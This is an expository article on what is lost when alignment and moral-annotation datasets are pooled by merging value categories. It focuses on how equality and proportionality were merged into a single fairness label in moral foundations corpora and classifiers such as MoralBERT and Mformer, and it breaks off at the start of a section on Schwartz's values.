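# What Is Lost When Value Categories Are Merged to Combine Alignment Datasets

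## Value labels, pooled datasets and what merging labels does

Alignment datasets are collections of human judgments about values, preferences and harms. Developers use them to train AI models towards behaviour that people endorse, and to test how well the training worked. Different teams built these datasets for different purposes and chose their own categories, so a text about unequal pay may be labelled "equality" in one dataset and "discrimination" in another. Anyone who combines datasets has to make the categories match, usually by replacing narrow categories with a broader one that can be applied across all the datasets. This gives more examples per category but removes the distinctions between the narrower categories. How much this loss matters depends on what people use the data for and how different the merged cases are.

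### Three kinds of data

A value annotation attaches one or more categories to a piece of text. The categories come from a value taxonomy, a fixed and sometimes nested list of values or harms. Many projects take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called "sanctity"), each with a virtue and an opposing vice. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, illustrate fairness with the sentence "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income." An annotator would label it "fairness" and perhaps also "care".

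A preference dataset holds judgments about which of two or more model responses is better. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes each item as a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the winner. Its example prompt asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response might say yes, because a hot dog is meat in a split roll, and the other might say it depends on individual beliefs. The annotator picks one, but the label doesn't record why. They may have liked the more confident answer or simply the one they agreed with.

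A red-team dataset consists of prompts or conversations written to test whether a model will produce harmful output. An example is "How do you build a bomb?", which came up in interviews with 22 people who make or reuse such datasets (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). Many red-team prompts are also labeled with a harm category, such as violence or self-harm.

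One collection effort can produce more than one of these kinds of data. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), participants tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two candidate replies at each turn. Each session therefore produced a red-team conversation and a series of comparisons.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to score responses. Developers then use its scores to train another model. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that turns the results of paired contests into ratings. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at

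P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores to lower a penalty, −ln P(chosen over rejected), summed over all pairs. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores change little. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and training makes a larger change, raising B's score and lowering A's. After many thousands of pairs, the scores rank responses roughly as the annotators did. In the next stage, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

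The annotator's criterion affects this procedure only by determining which response wins. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one part of the data and the more harmful response in another. A developer who combines the parts must first reverse the harmfulness choices. Both parts then have the same format, but "chosen" means more helpful in one and less harmful in the other.

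### Why people pool datasets

Pooling means combining separately collected datasets into one for training or evaluation. An obvious reason to do this is to get more data. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) worked with 2,648 tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic and 2,050 tweets by members of the US Congress, all with moral-foundation labels. They write that moral annotation is slow and that annotators often disagree. Red-team datasets can be even smaller. AdvBench, which is widely reused, has 500 entries.

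A large corpus may also contain few examples of a given category. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that purity appears in only 9.33% of the annotations in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which has 35,108 tweets. Splitting purity into its virtue and its vice leaves even fewer examples of each. Having too few examples of a category can severely impair a classifier. Guo and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on the pandemic tweets, which mostly concern care and harm, and it found none of the 45 fairness tweets in a sample of congressional posts.

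Low agreement makes the shortage worse, because noisy labels require more examples. Skorski and Landowska measured agreement on the fairness label at 0.63 in the Twitter corpus, 0.64 in a Reddit corpus and 0.36 in a set of news extracts labelled by crowdworkers. For a yes-or-no label, their measure equals twice the share of agreeing judgments minus one. Merging labels can help, because two annotators who disagree about which kind of fairness a text expresses can still agree on "fairness", but it does not always raise agreement. When Skorski and Landowska merged all five foundations into "any moral content", agreement was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.38 on Reddit, lower than for any single foundation. This is probably partly because annotators easily agree that a rare category is absent, and a broad category is seldom absent.

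People also pool datasets in the hope that a model will generalise beyond one source. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) combined four preference datasets because each mainly improved performance on only one of three tasks. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 examples of a single preference type, such as attitudes to risk, did best on that type and transferred poorly to others. Mixed training gave more even results but slightly lower accuracy on each type. Ten of the 22 red-team practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets for other reasons. Some did so because few alternatives were available at the time, and others because using the same data as earlier papers made for a fair comparison.

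Reward models are now commonly trained on pooled datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs from two public datasets and in-house data, and *MiCRo* (2025) used preference-700K, a collection assembled from many sources.

More data does not guarantee a better model. Guo and colleagues tested BERT, a standard language model of the time, on the Twitter corpus after training it on other sources. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. A perfect score is 1.

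| Training data | BERT's F1 on the Twitter corpus |
|---|---|
| Pandemic tweets | 0.20 |
| Congressional tweets | 0.31 |
| Pandemic and congressional tweets | 0.35 |
| The same, plus about 36,000 news extracts | 0.31 |

The news extracts were by far the largest addition, and they cancelled the gain. With a training method that discouraged the model from relying on source-specific features and gave rare labels more weight, adding them raised the score slightly, from 0.42 to 0.43. Most of the datasets in this experiment already shared one set of labels, so the improvements are evidence for pooling texts but don't show whether categories should be merged to do it.

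### Coarsening and the information it removes

Coarsening replaces several distinct labels (fine labels) with one broader label (the coarse label), which doesn't show which fine label an item had. An item's source label is the one it carried in its original dataset, under that dataset's definitions. For instance, *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) has separate labels for equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (getting what one's effort or merit deserves, also called desert). *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) merged these two labels into "fairness" to match two other corpora.

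Mathematically, coarsening is a many-to-one map. Write F for the fine label and C for the coarse label. Every value of F leads to exactly one value of C, but a single value of C may stand for several values of F. The information lost is the uncertainty about F that remains for someone who knows only C. Information theorists call it conditional entropy:

H(F|C) = Σ_c p(c) H(F|C=c)

where H(F|C=c) = −Σ_f p(f|c) log₂ p(f|c)

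If 60% of the items in a merged "fairness" class were about equality and 40% were about proportionality, the class has an entropy of −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits per item. The merge therefore loses nearly as much information about each fairness item as the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides, which is one bit. If fairness items make up a fifth of the corpus and the other labels don't change, the average loss across the corpus is 0.19 bits per item.

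Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, proved that, apart from the choice of units, this formula is the only measure of loss that satisfies three conditions: losses from successive steps add up, the loss when chance decides between two processes is the weighted average of their losses, and a slight change in the process changes the loss only slightly. The first condition is useful in practice because several teams often handle a dataset in turn. If one team merges equality and proportionality into "fairness" and another later merges "fairness" with care and the rest into "moral", the total loss is the sum of the losses from the two merges. A merge loses nothing when only one of the merged classes contains any items.

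Entropy depends only on how often categories occur, not on how much they matter. If 95% of the items in a merged class concern equality and the rest concern proportionality, the merge loses only 0.29 bits per item, even though the merged labels no longer show which items concerned proportionality.

### What a model can still learn from the text

The calculation assumes that someone sees only the label. Coarsening leaves the text in place, and a reader of the healthcare sentence above can tell without the fine label that it is about equality. If X is the text, the remaining uncertainty is H(F|C,X), which cannot exceed H(F|C) and may be close to zero when the texts are clear. The merge removes supervision, the training signal from which a model learns which cases to treat differently.

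An experiment on image recognition shows that a network trained on merged labels can still learn to distinguish the original classes. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships another. They trained a network on the five coarse labels until it made no errors on the training data. Within each merged class, the network's internal representations, the numbers it computes for each picture just before its final answer, still fell into two groups. The researchers clustered these representations and fitted a simple classifier to the clusters, which recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on new pictures. The same network does only slightly better when trained on all ten labels.

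However, the researchers knew to search for two groups in each class, and dogs and aeroplanes look nothing alike, whereas arguments from equality and from merit may share most of their vocabulary. More recent evidence from preference data is more mixed, with the lost distinction only partly recoverable. Movva and colleagues took datasets in which the only label was the winning response and had a program search for recurring differences between responses, such as tone or willingness to refuse. For 5,000 comparisons, the annotators had also written down their reasons, which the program never saw. At least one of the differences it found matched the annotator's stated reason in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for differences picked at random.

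Recovering the distinction also takes a deliberate effort that ordinary training does not include. If two models assign "fairness" to the same texts with the same confidence, but only one represents equality and proportionality separately, both receive the same training penalty. Training on the coarse labels therefore gives no advantage to the model that separates them, and if that model later has to treat the two differently, it has had no examples of how.

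### A coarse label changes meaning with its sources

The average for a coarse class is a weighted average over the fine classes inside it, and the weights depend on which datasets were pooled. Suppose people approve of 70% of responses that appeal to equality and 40% of those that appeal to proportionality. If equality makes up 80% of the fairness items in one source and 20% in another, with proportionality making up the rest, approval of "fairness" responses is 64% in the first and 46% in the second. People's opinions are the same in both sources, but an analyst who saw only the coarse label could easily report an 18-point disagreement about fairness. Guo and colleagues warn of a related hazard, Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

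Datasets differ in their definitions as well as their proportions. Guo and colleagues define the fairness foundation as "proportionality, justice and rights", whereas the example sentence from Skorski and Landowska is about equal access. In preference data, the label "preferred" can be given to opposite kinds of behaviour. Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A reward model trained on a pool drawn mostly from Anthropic's data therefore learns to favour caution with such requests, while one trained mostly on LMArena data learns something close to the opposite.

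### The statistical case for merging

Against all this stands a serious argument from small samples. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the approval rate for each of two fine classes, with n items in each. Let s² be the variance of the outcome within a class and D the true difference between the two rates. If the analyst keeps the classes apart, each estimate has an expected squared error of s²/n, all of it sampling noise. Merging doubles the sample and halves the noise to s²/2n. But the merged average aims at the midpoint between the two true rates and so misses each of them by D/2, which adds D²/4 to the squared error. Merging therefore gives the better estimate when

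D²/4 + s²/2n < s²/n, that is, when D² < 2s²/n.

For a yes-or-no outcome, s² is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half the answers are yes. The thresholds below use that value.

| Items in each class | Merging gives the lower error if D is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |

When the true difference is five percentage points (D = 0.05) and each class has 50 items, the squared error is 0.0050 for separate estimates and 0.0031 for the merged one, so merging is more accurate. With 5,000 items per class, the merged estimate has about thirteen times the squared error of the separate ones. Researchers may well be right to merge the smallest and rarest categories, but the case for merging weakens as pooling adds data.

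Real categories seldom have equal numbers of items. With n₁ and n₂ items, the condition becomes D² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), and for classes of 50 and 5,000 the threshold for D is about 0.07. The bias is also no longer equal for the two classes. The merged average almost equals the larger class's rate, so the estimate for the smaller class is off by 99% of the difference between the two rates. A good overall average is therefore little reassurance if the rare category is the one a developer worries about.

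The argument supports averaging over two classes, but an analyst can do that while keeping the fine labels in the file. Deleting them doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and it leaves no way to check whether D is small. A merge that made sense at 50 items per class is then hard to revisit at 5,000.

### Losses that have other causes

Two other common steps in preparing data also discard information, and their effects are easily mistaken for those of merging categories. One is combining several annotators' answers into one. Each tweet in the Twitter corpus has between three and eight annotations, which most users of the corpus reduce to a single answer. Guo and colleagues kept the majority label and threw out tweets without a majority. Skorski and Landowska note that other researchers apply a category if even one annotator chose it. Both rules keep the full list of categories but hide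 who disagreed. Ren and colleagues kept every annotator's own labels and gave their model an adjustable component for each person. Its average F1 in predicting individual judgments rose from 62.6 to 72.8 on a scale of 100, which means that much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between annotators rather than carelessness. Ren and colleagues also mention earlier studies that merged each foundation's virtue with its vice. Unlike combining annotators' answers, this coarsens the categories themselves, and it would remove information even if all the annotators agreed.

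The other step is dropping metadata, the facts about an item besides its text and label. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French using a form with 31 fields, including who annotated the items, whether the text was a translation and whether the annotation guidelines were public. They found at least ten non-equivalent harm taxonomies. They kept each dataset's original categories word for word beside their own mapping, because any crosswalk, a written table of how one taxonomy's categories correspond to another's, rests on judgments that a later reader may want to redo. Missing metadata can cause errors even where the labels are intact. One Swahili resource of 101,014 labelled items consisted of three corpora that were already in the audit. Without a record of where the items came from,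 anyone pooling these datasets would have counted the same tweets again, and the Swahili data would have looked roughly four times as large as they were.

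## Equality and desert merged into one fairness label

Two people paint a house for $900. One works for 20 hours and the other for 10. If they split the money equally, each gets $450, but if they divide it by what each deserves for the hours worked, the first gets $600 and the second $300. People can reasonably call either division fair, so a language model asked for advice has to recommend one or explain the difference. Training data that labels both answers "fairness" doesn't help it do either. Researchers who combine moral datasets have merged equality and desert into one label, even where the original annotators kept them apart.

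### Why the two principles conflict

Equality and desert can each settle how to divide something, but dividing equally requires knowing only how many people have a claim, while dividing by desert requires knowing what each of them did. If two painters work 15 hours each, both principles divide their pay the same way, but the results differ if their hours differ.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that a just distribution gives people shares in proportion to their merit, and that quarrels begin when unequal people get equal shares. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made the best-known argument against desert, which is that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, and that even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. If one of two painters worked less because of poor health, paying by the hour rewards the other for good luck. Defenders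 of desert reply that equal shares ignore choices as well as luck, since a painter who slept through the afternoon would earn as much as one who worked.

Many people accept equality in some areas of life and desert in others. They want equal votes and equal treatment in court, but wages that depend on work. They have to distinguish the two principles to decide which one applies in a given case.

### How psychologists came to split fairness

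Moral foundations theory originally had one category for equality and desert. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, after searching anthropology and evolutionary and cultural psychology for concerns on which societies build their moral codes. Fairness was one of their five candidates. Under criteria set out in later work, a new foundation should be common in people's judgments of one another, trigger quick emotional reactions, appear in many cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an evolutionary explanation.

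Researchers measured the five concerns with the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For one of its fairness items, respondents rate how much it matters to their moral judgments "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". People with high fairness scores tended to value social justice and to reject the dominance of some groups over others, so the scale probably measured concern for equality more than concern for proportionality. Even so, some critics complained that moral foundations theory neglected equality, while others wanted to add proportionality.

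Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), answered both criticisms by replacing fairness with separate scales for equality and proportionality. (WEIRD describes societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Their questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, cut down from 116 over several surveys. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5.

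The main survey covered 3,902 people in 19 populations outside the United States. One equality statement was that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality statement was that harder-working people should end up with more. Applying either strictly would mean rejecting the other, but people's answers to the two were almost unrelated. Atari and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups statements that people answer in similar ways. The equal-income statement had a loading (the strength of its link to a group) of 0.88 on equality and 0.00 on proportionality, while the hard-work statement had loadings of 0.02 and 0.72.

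Across the 19 populations, the average correlation between the two scales was 0.21, so each score accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other (0.21 squared). The correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, where the shared variation is 22%. A single fairness score would therefore be a poor summary almost everywhere, and worst in countries like Belgium. Part of the positive correlation may come from a general tendency to agree with statements, which raises both scores.

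The two scales also had opposite relationships with politics. Atari and colleagues used all six foundation scores together to predict where people placed themselves on a 10-point scale from left to right. An extra point on equality predicted a position 0.57 points further left, and an extra point on proportionality predicted a position 0.30 points further right. Suppose one person scores 4 on equality and 3 on proportionality, another scores 3 and 4, and their other scores are the same. Averaging the two scales gives both people a fairness score of 3.5, but the model predicts that the first is 0.87 points to the left of the second.

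American evidence on proportionality and politics is less consistent. In *All Things Being Equal*, Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,998 US adults and split them at random into two halves to check the results from one against the other. An "Equity" scale predicted political leaning in both halves, but proportionality separated conservatives from liberals in only one. They suggest that proportionality may matter to people whatever their politics. The MFQ-2 averages fit this suggestion, since proportionality scored higher than equality in all 19 populations. The case for splitting fairness requires only that concerns about equality and desert vary separately, not that conservatives care more about desert.

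The word "equity" can mislead anyone who matches categories by name. Skurka and colleagues contrast it with proportionality, whereas earlier psychologists used it to mean proportionality. Atari and colleagues avoided the word for this reason, noting that in recent debates it has come to mean equal outcomes across groups.

The questionnaire evidence is also narrower than its category names suggest. All six equality statements concern money, resources or rewards, and none mentions discrimination. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that people's views on equal shares are separate from their views on reward for effort. They are little evidence about equal treatment by police or employers, which people who label texts also count as "equality".

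### Two corpora with different labels

Two widely used collections of social-media posts reflect the older and newer versions of the theory. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, released in 2020, covers subjects such as Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. It has one label for fairness and one for its vice, which most later papers call "cheating". The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which has 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums, labels equality and proportionality separately. Its equality label also covers complaints of discrimination and prejudice, and its proportionality label covers complaints of corruption and nepotism.

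At least half of the annotators chose equality for 1,325 comments and proportionality for 983. If we treat each label as a separate item, merging the two categories loses 0.98 bits per fairness label, close to the maximum of one bit. The ratio of equality to proportionality labels also varies a good deal between forums.

| Subreddit | Equality | Proportionality | Equality as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
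| r/Conservative (US politics) | 200 | 84 | 70% |
| r/worldnews | 249 | 127 | 66% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 145 | 103 | 58% |
| r/confession | 69 | 101 | 41% |
| r/antiwork | 132 | 202 | 40% |

The researchers chose r/antiwork to represent moral language on the left and r/Conservative to represent the right. The left-wing forum talks less about equality than the right-wing one, the opposite of what the questionnaire results would suggest. The labels record which concern a comment raises, and someone who complains that hard work goes unrewarded is appealing to desert, whatever their politics. With merged labels, an analyst would see 334 fairness labels in one forum and 284 in the other, and would miss this difference.

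The boundary between the two labels is not always clear. The annotation guide lists "injustice" as a typical word for equality, yet it labels a complaint about injustice, tweeted with the Black Lives Matter hashtag, as proportionality. This is one of six tweets from the Twitter corpus that the guide relabels, two as equality and four as proportionality. Another of the six, which reports a crowd chanting "No justice, no peace", was originally labeled "non-moral". Anyone splitting the Twitter corpus's fairness label would therefore also have to reread tweets that don't have that label.

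The Reddit team had to merge the labels itself to test classifiers across the two corpora. If a classifier trained on Reddit predicted equality or proportionality for a tweet, the team counted the prediction as fairness. If a classifier trained on tweets predicted fairness for Reddit text, the team counted the prediction as both equality and proportionality, because the classifier could not distinguish them. The scores below are F1 on tweets for BERT, the language model used in the pooling experiments described earlier.

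| Foundation | Trained on tweets | Trained on Reddit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

All five scores fall, as expected on a new platform, but fairness falls by far the most. When the Reddit-trained classifiers labeled a tweet "fairness", they were right 76% of the time, but they found only 23% of the fairness tweets. One explanation is that annotators of the Twitter corpus applied "fairness" to more than equality and desert combined, for example to general protests against injustice. The proportionality classifier, which does poorly even on Reddit, may also explain some of the gap. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* expresses the hope that someone will relabel the Twitter corpus with the two finer categories.

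### How MoralBERT and Mformer merged them

Two teams have since built classifiers using both corpora. Both teams merged the Reddit labels to match the Twitter ones, but they differed on almost every other decision.

*MoralBERT* (Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2024) pools 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination to train a separate BERT-based classifier for each virtue and vice. It keeps a label if at least half of the annotators chose it. The Reddit corpus doesn't record whether a comment expresses a virtue or a vice, so the paper uses VADER, a tool that scores how positive or negative a text sounds, to make the split. This divides the Reddit comments about equality and proportionality into 623 examples of "fairness" and 841 of "cheating".

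But a negative tone doesn't reliably indicate a vice. Someone can describe a cheat's punishment with delight, or demand equal pay angrily. In the tweets, "cheating" means that an annotator judged the text to be about a violation of fairness. In the Reddit comments, it means that annotators found equality or proportionality and the software detected a negative mood. A complaint about racial discrimination and a complaint about a lazy colleague's promotion can both end up labeled "cheating", which fits neither very well. Reddit comments make up about 28% of the pool's "cheating" examples.

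In one of the Reddit comments that Preniqi and colleagues print, the writer doesn't care whether a government has equal numbers of men and women in its cabinet and hopes only "that the best people are chosen", adding that this is what equality should be like. The comment uses the word "equality" but rejects equal outcomes in favour of merit. The human label is "fairness", and GPT-4 and MoralBERT both predicted "fairness". Because that label covers both equality and desert, it doesn't show which one the writer favoured.

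*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* used a larger pool of 34,987 tweets, 34,262 sentences from news articles and 17,886 comments from an earlier release of the Reddit corpus. It applied a label if even one annotator had chosen it, and merged each virtue with its vice as well as equality with proportionality. The paper merges virtues and vices because cultures disagree about what counts as a virtue, annotators add noise when they judge whether something is a virtue or a vice, and some datasets don't record the distinction. It also calls it "somewhat naïve" to treat the distinction as positive or negative sentiment, which is how MoralBERT's Reddit labels were produced a year later. The main text offers no comparable argument for merging equality with proportionality, beyond the need for the same five labels in every source.

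These choices change how often "fairness" appears in what is nominally the same corpus.

| | Reddit corpus | MoralBERT | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators needed for a label | Half | Half | One |
| Equality and proportionality | Separate | Merged | Merged |
| Virtue and vice | Not recorded | Guessed from sentiment | Merged |
| Comments with any fairness label | At most 14% | About 10% | About 30% |

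The label can also depend on whether a researcher counts votes before or after merging the categories. Suppose three people read a comment, and one chooses equality, one proportionality and one neither. If the researcher counts votes first, neither label reaches half and the comment gets no fairness label. If the researcher merges first, two of the three have voted for fairness and the comment gets the label. Under Mformer's rule, it gets the label in either case. Merging first keeps the two annotators' shared judgment that the comment concerns fairness, but hides their disagreement over whether it concerns equality or proportionality.

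Mformer's training data also dropped a category called "thin morality". Annotators of the Reddit comments used it for judgments such as "What he did was absolutely wrong", which condemn something without giving a reason that fits any of the six foundations. It was the most common moral label in the corpus, with 2,414 comments, ahead of care with 2,032. Mformer's training data used these comments as negative examples for every foundation, just like comments with no moral content. That is accurate for a classifier that only has to detect foundations, but a user would be wrong to take low scores on all five of Mformer's foundations as a sign that a text has no moral content.

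Even the broad label has no settled meaning. The papers describe it as follows.

| Source | Description of fairness |
|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Proportionality, justice and rights |
| Preniqi and colleagues | Unfair treatment, inequality and justice |
| *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* | Equal treatment and reward |

Guo and colleagues' description of fairness includes desert but not equality, while Preniqi and colleagues' includes inequality but not desert. Annotators followed separate instructions, so these short summaries didn't affect the labels, but they do affect how readers interpret the results. A high fairness score will suggest concern about merit to readers of the first paper and concern about inequality to readers of the second. "Cheating" is also classified inconsistently, as the vice of fairness in MoralBERT but among the vices of loyalty in the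 Reddit corpus.

### Training a model to ignore where a text came from

Pooled sources differ in style and subject as well as labels. A classifier might learn that hashtags about protests signal fairness, a cue that would be useless for news articles. Domain-adversarial training discourages such shortcuts. Guo and colleagues introduced it to moral classification, and Preniqi and colleagues used it in one version of MoralBERT.

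The method begins with an encoder, in this case BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers. One classifier uses these numbers to predict the moral labels, and another uses them to guess which dataset the text came from. Training improves the second classifier's guesses while adjusting the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the numbers reveal less and less about the source. The quantity that the encoder's training reduces is

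L = L_moral + λ₁L_rec + λ₂L_trans − λ₃L_source

L_moral is the error on moral labels, and L_source is the error in guessing the source. Because of the minus sign, the encoder has a lower loss when the source is harder to guess. The two middle terms limit the damage by keeping the numbers close to those BERT would otherwise produce, and the λs set the weight of each term. Guo and colleagues warn that if the source classifier is too powerful, it "easily wipes out useful information". They leave the classifier out for the first 15 of 60 passes through the data, then gradually increase its influence.

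The distinction between equality and desert could be among the information that the method wipes out. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of fairness texts from two sources, and 80% of them are about equality in one source and 20% in the other. Anyone who knew which kind of fairness a text expressed could guess its source correctly 80% of the time. So if the numbers reveal nothing about the source, they can't fully reveal the kind of fairness either. Write Z for the numbers, D for the source and F for the fine label. If Z determines F, then

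I(Z;D) ≥ I(F;D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. In this example I(F;D) is 0.28 bits, whereas complete success at hiding the source would require I(Z;D) to be zero.

The same conflict arises between care and fairness whenever one source contains more care than another. In that case, losing the difference between the two values would raise L_moral, so training also pushes the encoder to keep it. After equality and desert are merged, L_moral no longer directly counters the pressure to remove the difference between them in order to hide the source. If the fine labels stay in the training data, losing this distinction would raise L_moral too.

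Guo and colleagues give the moral classifier the name of each text's source as an extra input. This lets it account for some labels being more common in one source than another. But the extra input is identical for every text from the same source, so it can't help separate equality texts from desert texts within that source.

This loss is plausible but not established, since neither team measured whether it occurs. The four datasets that Guo and colleagues used have no separate labels for the two principles. Preniqi and colleagues had Reddit comments with both labels, but reported results only for the merged labels. One could test for the loss directly and fairly easily by training the encoder with and without the source classifier, then comparing how well a simple model can tell equality comments from proportionality comments using each encoder's output.

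There is some indirect evidence that hiding the source can remove moral information. In tests on data from the same sources, adversarial training raised MoralBERT's average F1 from 0.45 to 0.48 but, in a separate experiment, lowered the score for "oppression" from 0.45 to 0.40. Since this can happen to a category with its own label, a category without one has even less protection.

The benefit of hiding the source was also fairly small. With three training datasets, Guo and colleagues raised the score on the Twitter corpus from 0.31 to 0.43, but the source classifier accounted for only 0.02 of that rise. The rest came when they gave rare labels more weight, which doesn't push the encoder to discard anything. Their comparison doesn't include the weighting alone, so it can't show whether the source classifier was needed, but a developer who wants to preserve fine distinctions would do well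 to try the weighting first.

### What the accuracy scores measure

Both merged classifiers outperformed the alternatives available at the time. Mformer had an AUC of 0.85 for fairness and at least 0.83 for every other foundation, which was 4–12% better than the next-best method. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random text with the label above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On four datasets from outside the pool, Mformer improved on earlier methods by up to 17%. On data from its own sources, the adversarial version of MoralBERT had an average F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4 given only instructions and 0.26 for a word-list method. But on Facebook posts, after training only on Twitter and Reddit, it scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.25.

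Most of these comparisons are between methods. Mformer's next-best competitor learned from the same pool, so Mformer's lead shows that it is a better model, not that pooling helped. But Guo and colleagues keep the method fixed and vary the data, and the gains from adding sources are modest. On tweets by members of Congress, their full method scored 0.38 after training on the Twitter corpus alone and 0.40 with the pandemic tweets added. Adding news articles as well lowered the score to 0.38.

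None of the three papers compares a classifier trained on merged labels with one trained on separate labels, so they can't show what was lost in the merge. The test labels are merged too, so treating equality and desert as the same thing doesn't lower a model's score.

A merged score can also hide a failure on one of the two principles. In the Reddit corpus, BERT classifiers trained on the separate labels found 56% of the equality comments and 33% of the proportionality comments. Weighted by category size, the combined figure would be about 46%, assuming neither classifier caught comments the other had missed. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that the system misses two-thirds of the proportionality comments. If equality comments made up 90% of the test data, the combined figure would rise to 54% even though the classifiers had not improved.

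The texts that Mformer rates highest for fairness show how much the label covers. Two of them, both scoring 0.99, are a tweet about "humanity & equality" after a shooting and a Reddit comment complaining that the same money is taxed when someone earns it, when they give it away and when the recipient spends it. The tweet appeals to equal standing, while the comment is closer to the idea that people are entitled to what they have earned, so the two writers could easily disagree about inheritance tax.

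This ambiguity carries over into studies that use the scores. The Mformer team applied the model to tweets about political controversies. The odds of an appeal to fairness were about twice as high in tweets supporting legal abortion as in tweets opposing it. They were about ten times as high in tweets rejecting concern about climate change as in tweets sharing it, though with a wide margin of error. The team read some of the climate tweets and found complaints about the unfair treatment of people with dissenting views. The score alone couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't distinguish a demand for equal rights from a complaint about undeserved treatment.

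### Classifiers that keep six foundations

Skorski and Landowska's 2025 agreement figures still use a single fairness label for the Reddit corpus, but the 2026 revision of *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* includes classifiers that keep equality and proportionality separate. The table gives F1 scores for these classifiers when trained on one label at a time.

| Model | Equality | Proportionality |
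|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the corpus | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| BERT, trained on the corpus | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Keeping the labels separate is therefore feasible, but proportionality is hard to detect. Having fewer examples than equality may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BERT scored 0.51 for purity, which has only 323 examples. Purity has a distinctive vocabulary of disgust and sacredness, whereas people can say that someone deserves something in almost any words. BERT's score for proportionality also ranged from 0.16 on French politics to 0.42 on US politics.

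The team also gave four language models written definitions of all six foundations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, had an average F1 of 0.35 across the labels with the definitions, compared with 0.25 when given 20 labelled examples instead. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3 8B did slightly better with examples. All of these models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do with the same definitions. The scores do suggest caution about using a small classifier to split the Twitter corpus's fairness label automatically. BERT missed two-thirds of the proportionality comments even on the platform it was trained on, so people would have to check its labels, including on tweets where it found neither principle.

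## Schwartz's values at nineteen, ten and four categories

Psychologists took 19 years to split fairness into equality and proportionality, and datasets labelled during that time still use the older category. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, by contrast, lets its users choose how finely to divide values. Schwartz, a psychologist, published a list of ten values in 1992, and in 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same range of values into 19. Users can also group either list into four broad categories. People who pool datasets can therefore convert all the labels to a coarser level, which makes the theory a good test of whether a merge is safe when the taxonomy's designers approve of it.

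### A circle of related motivations

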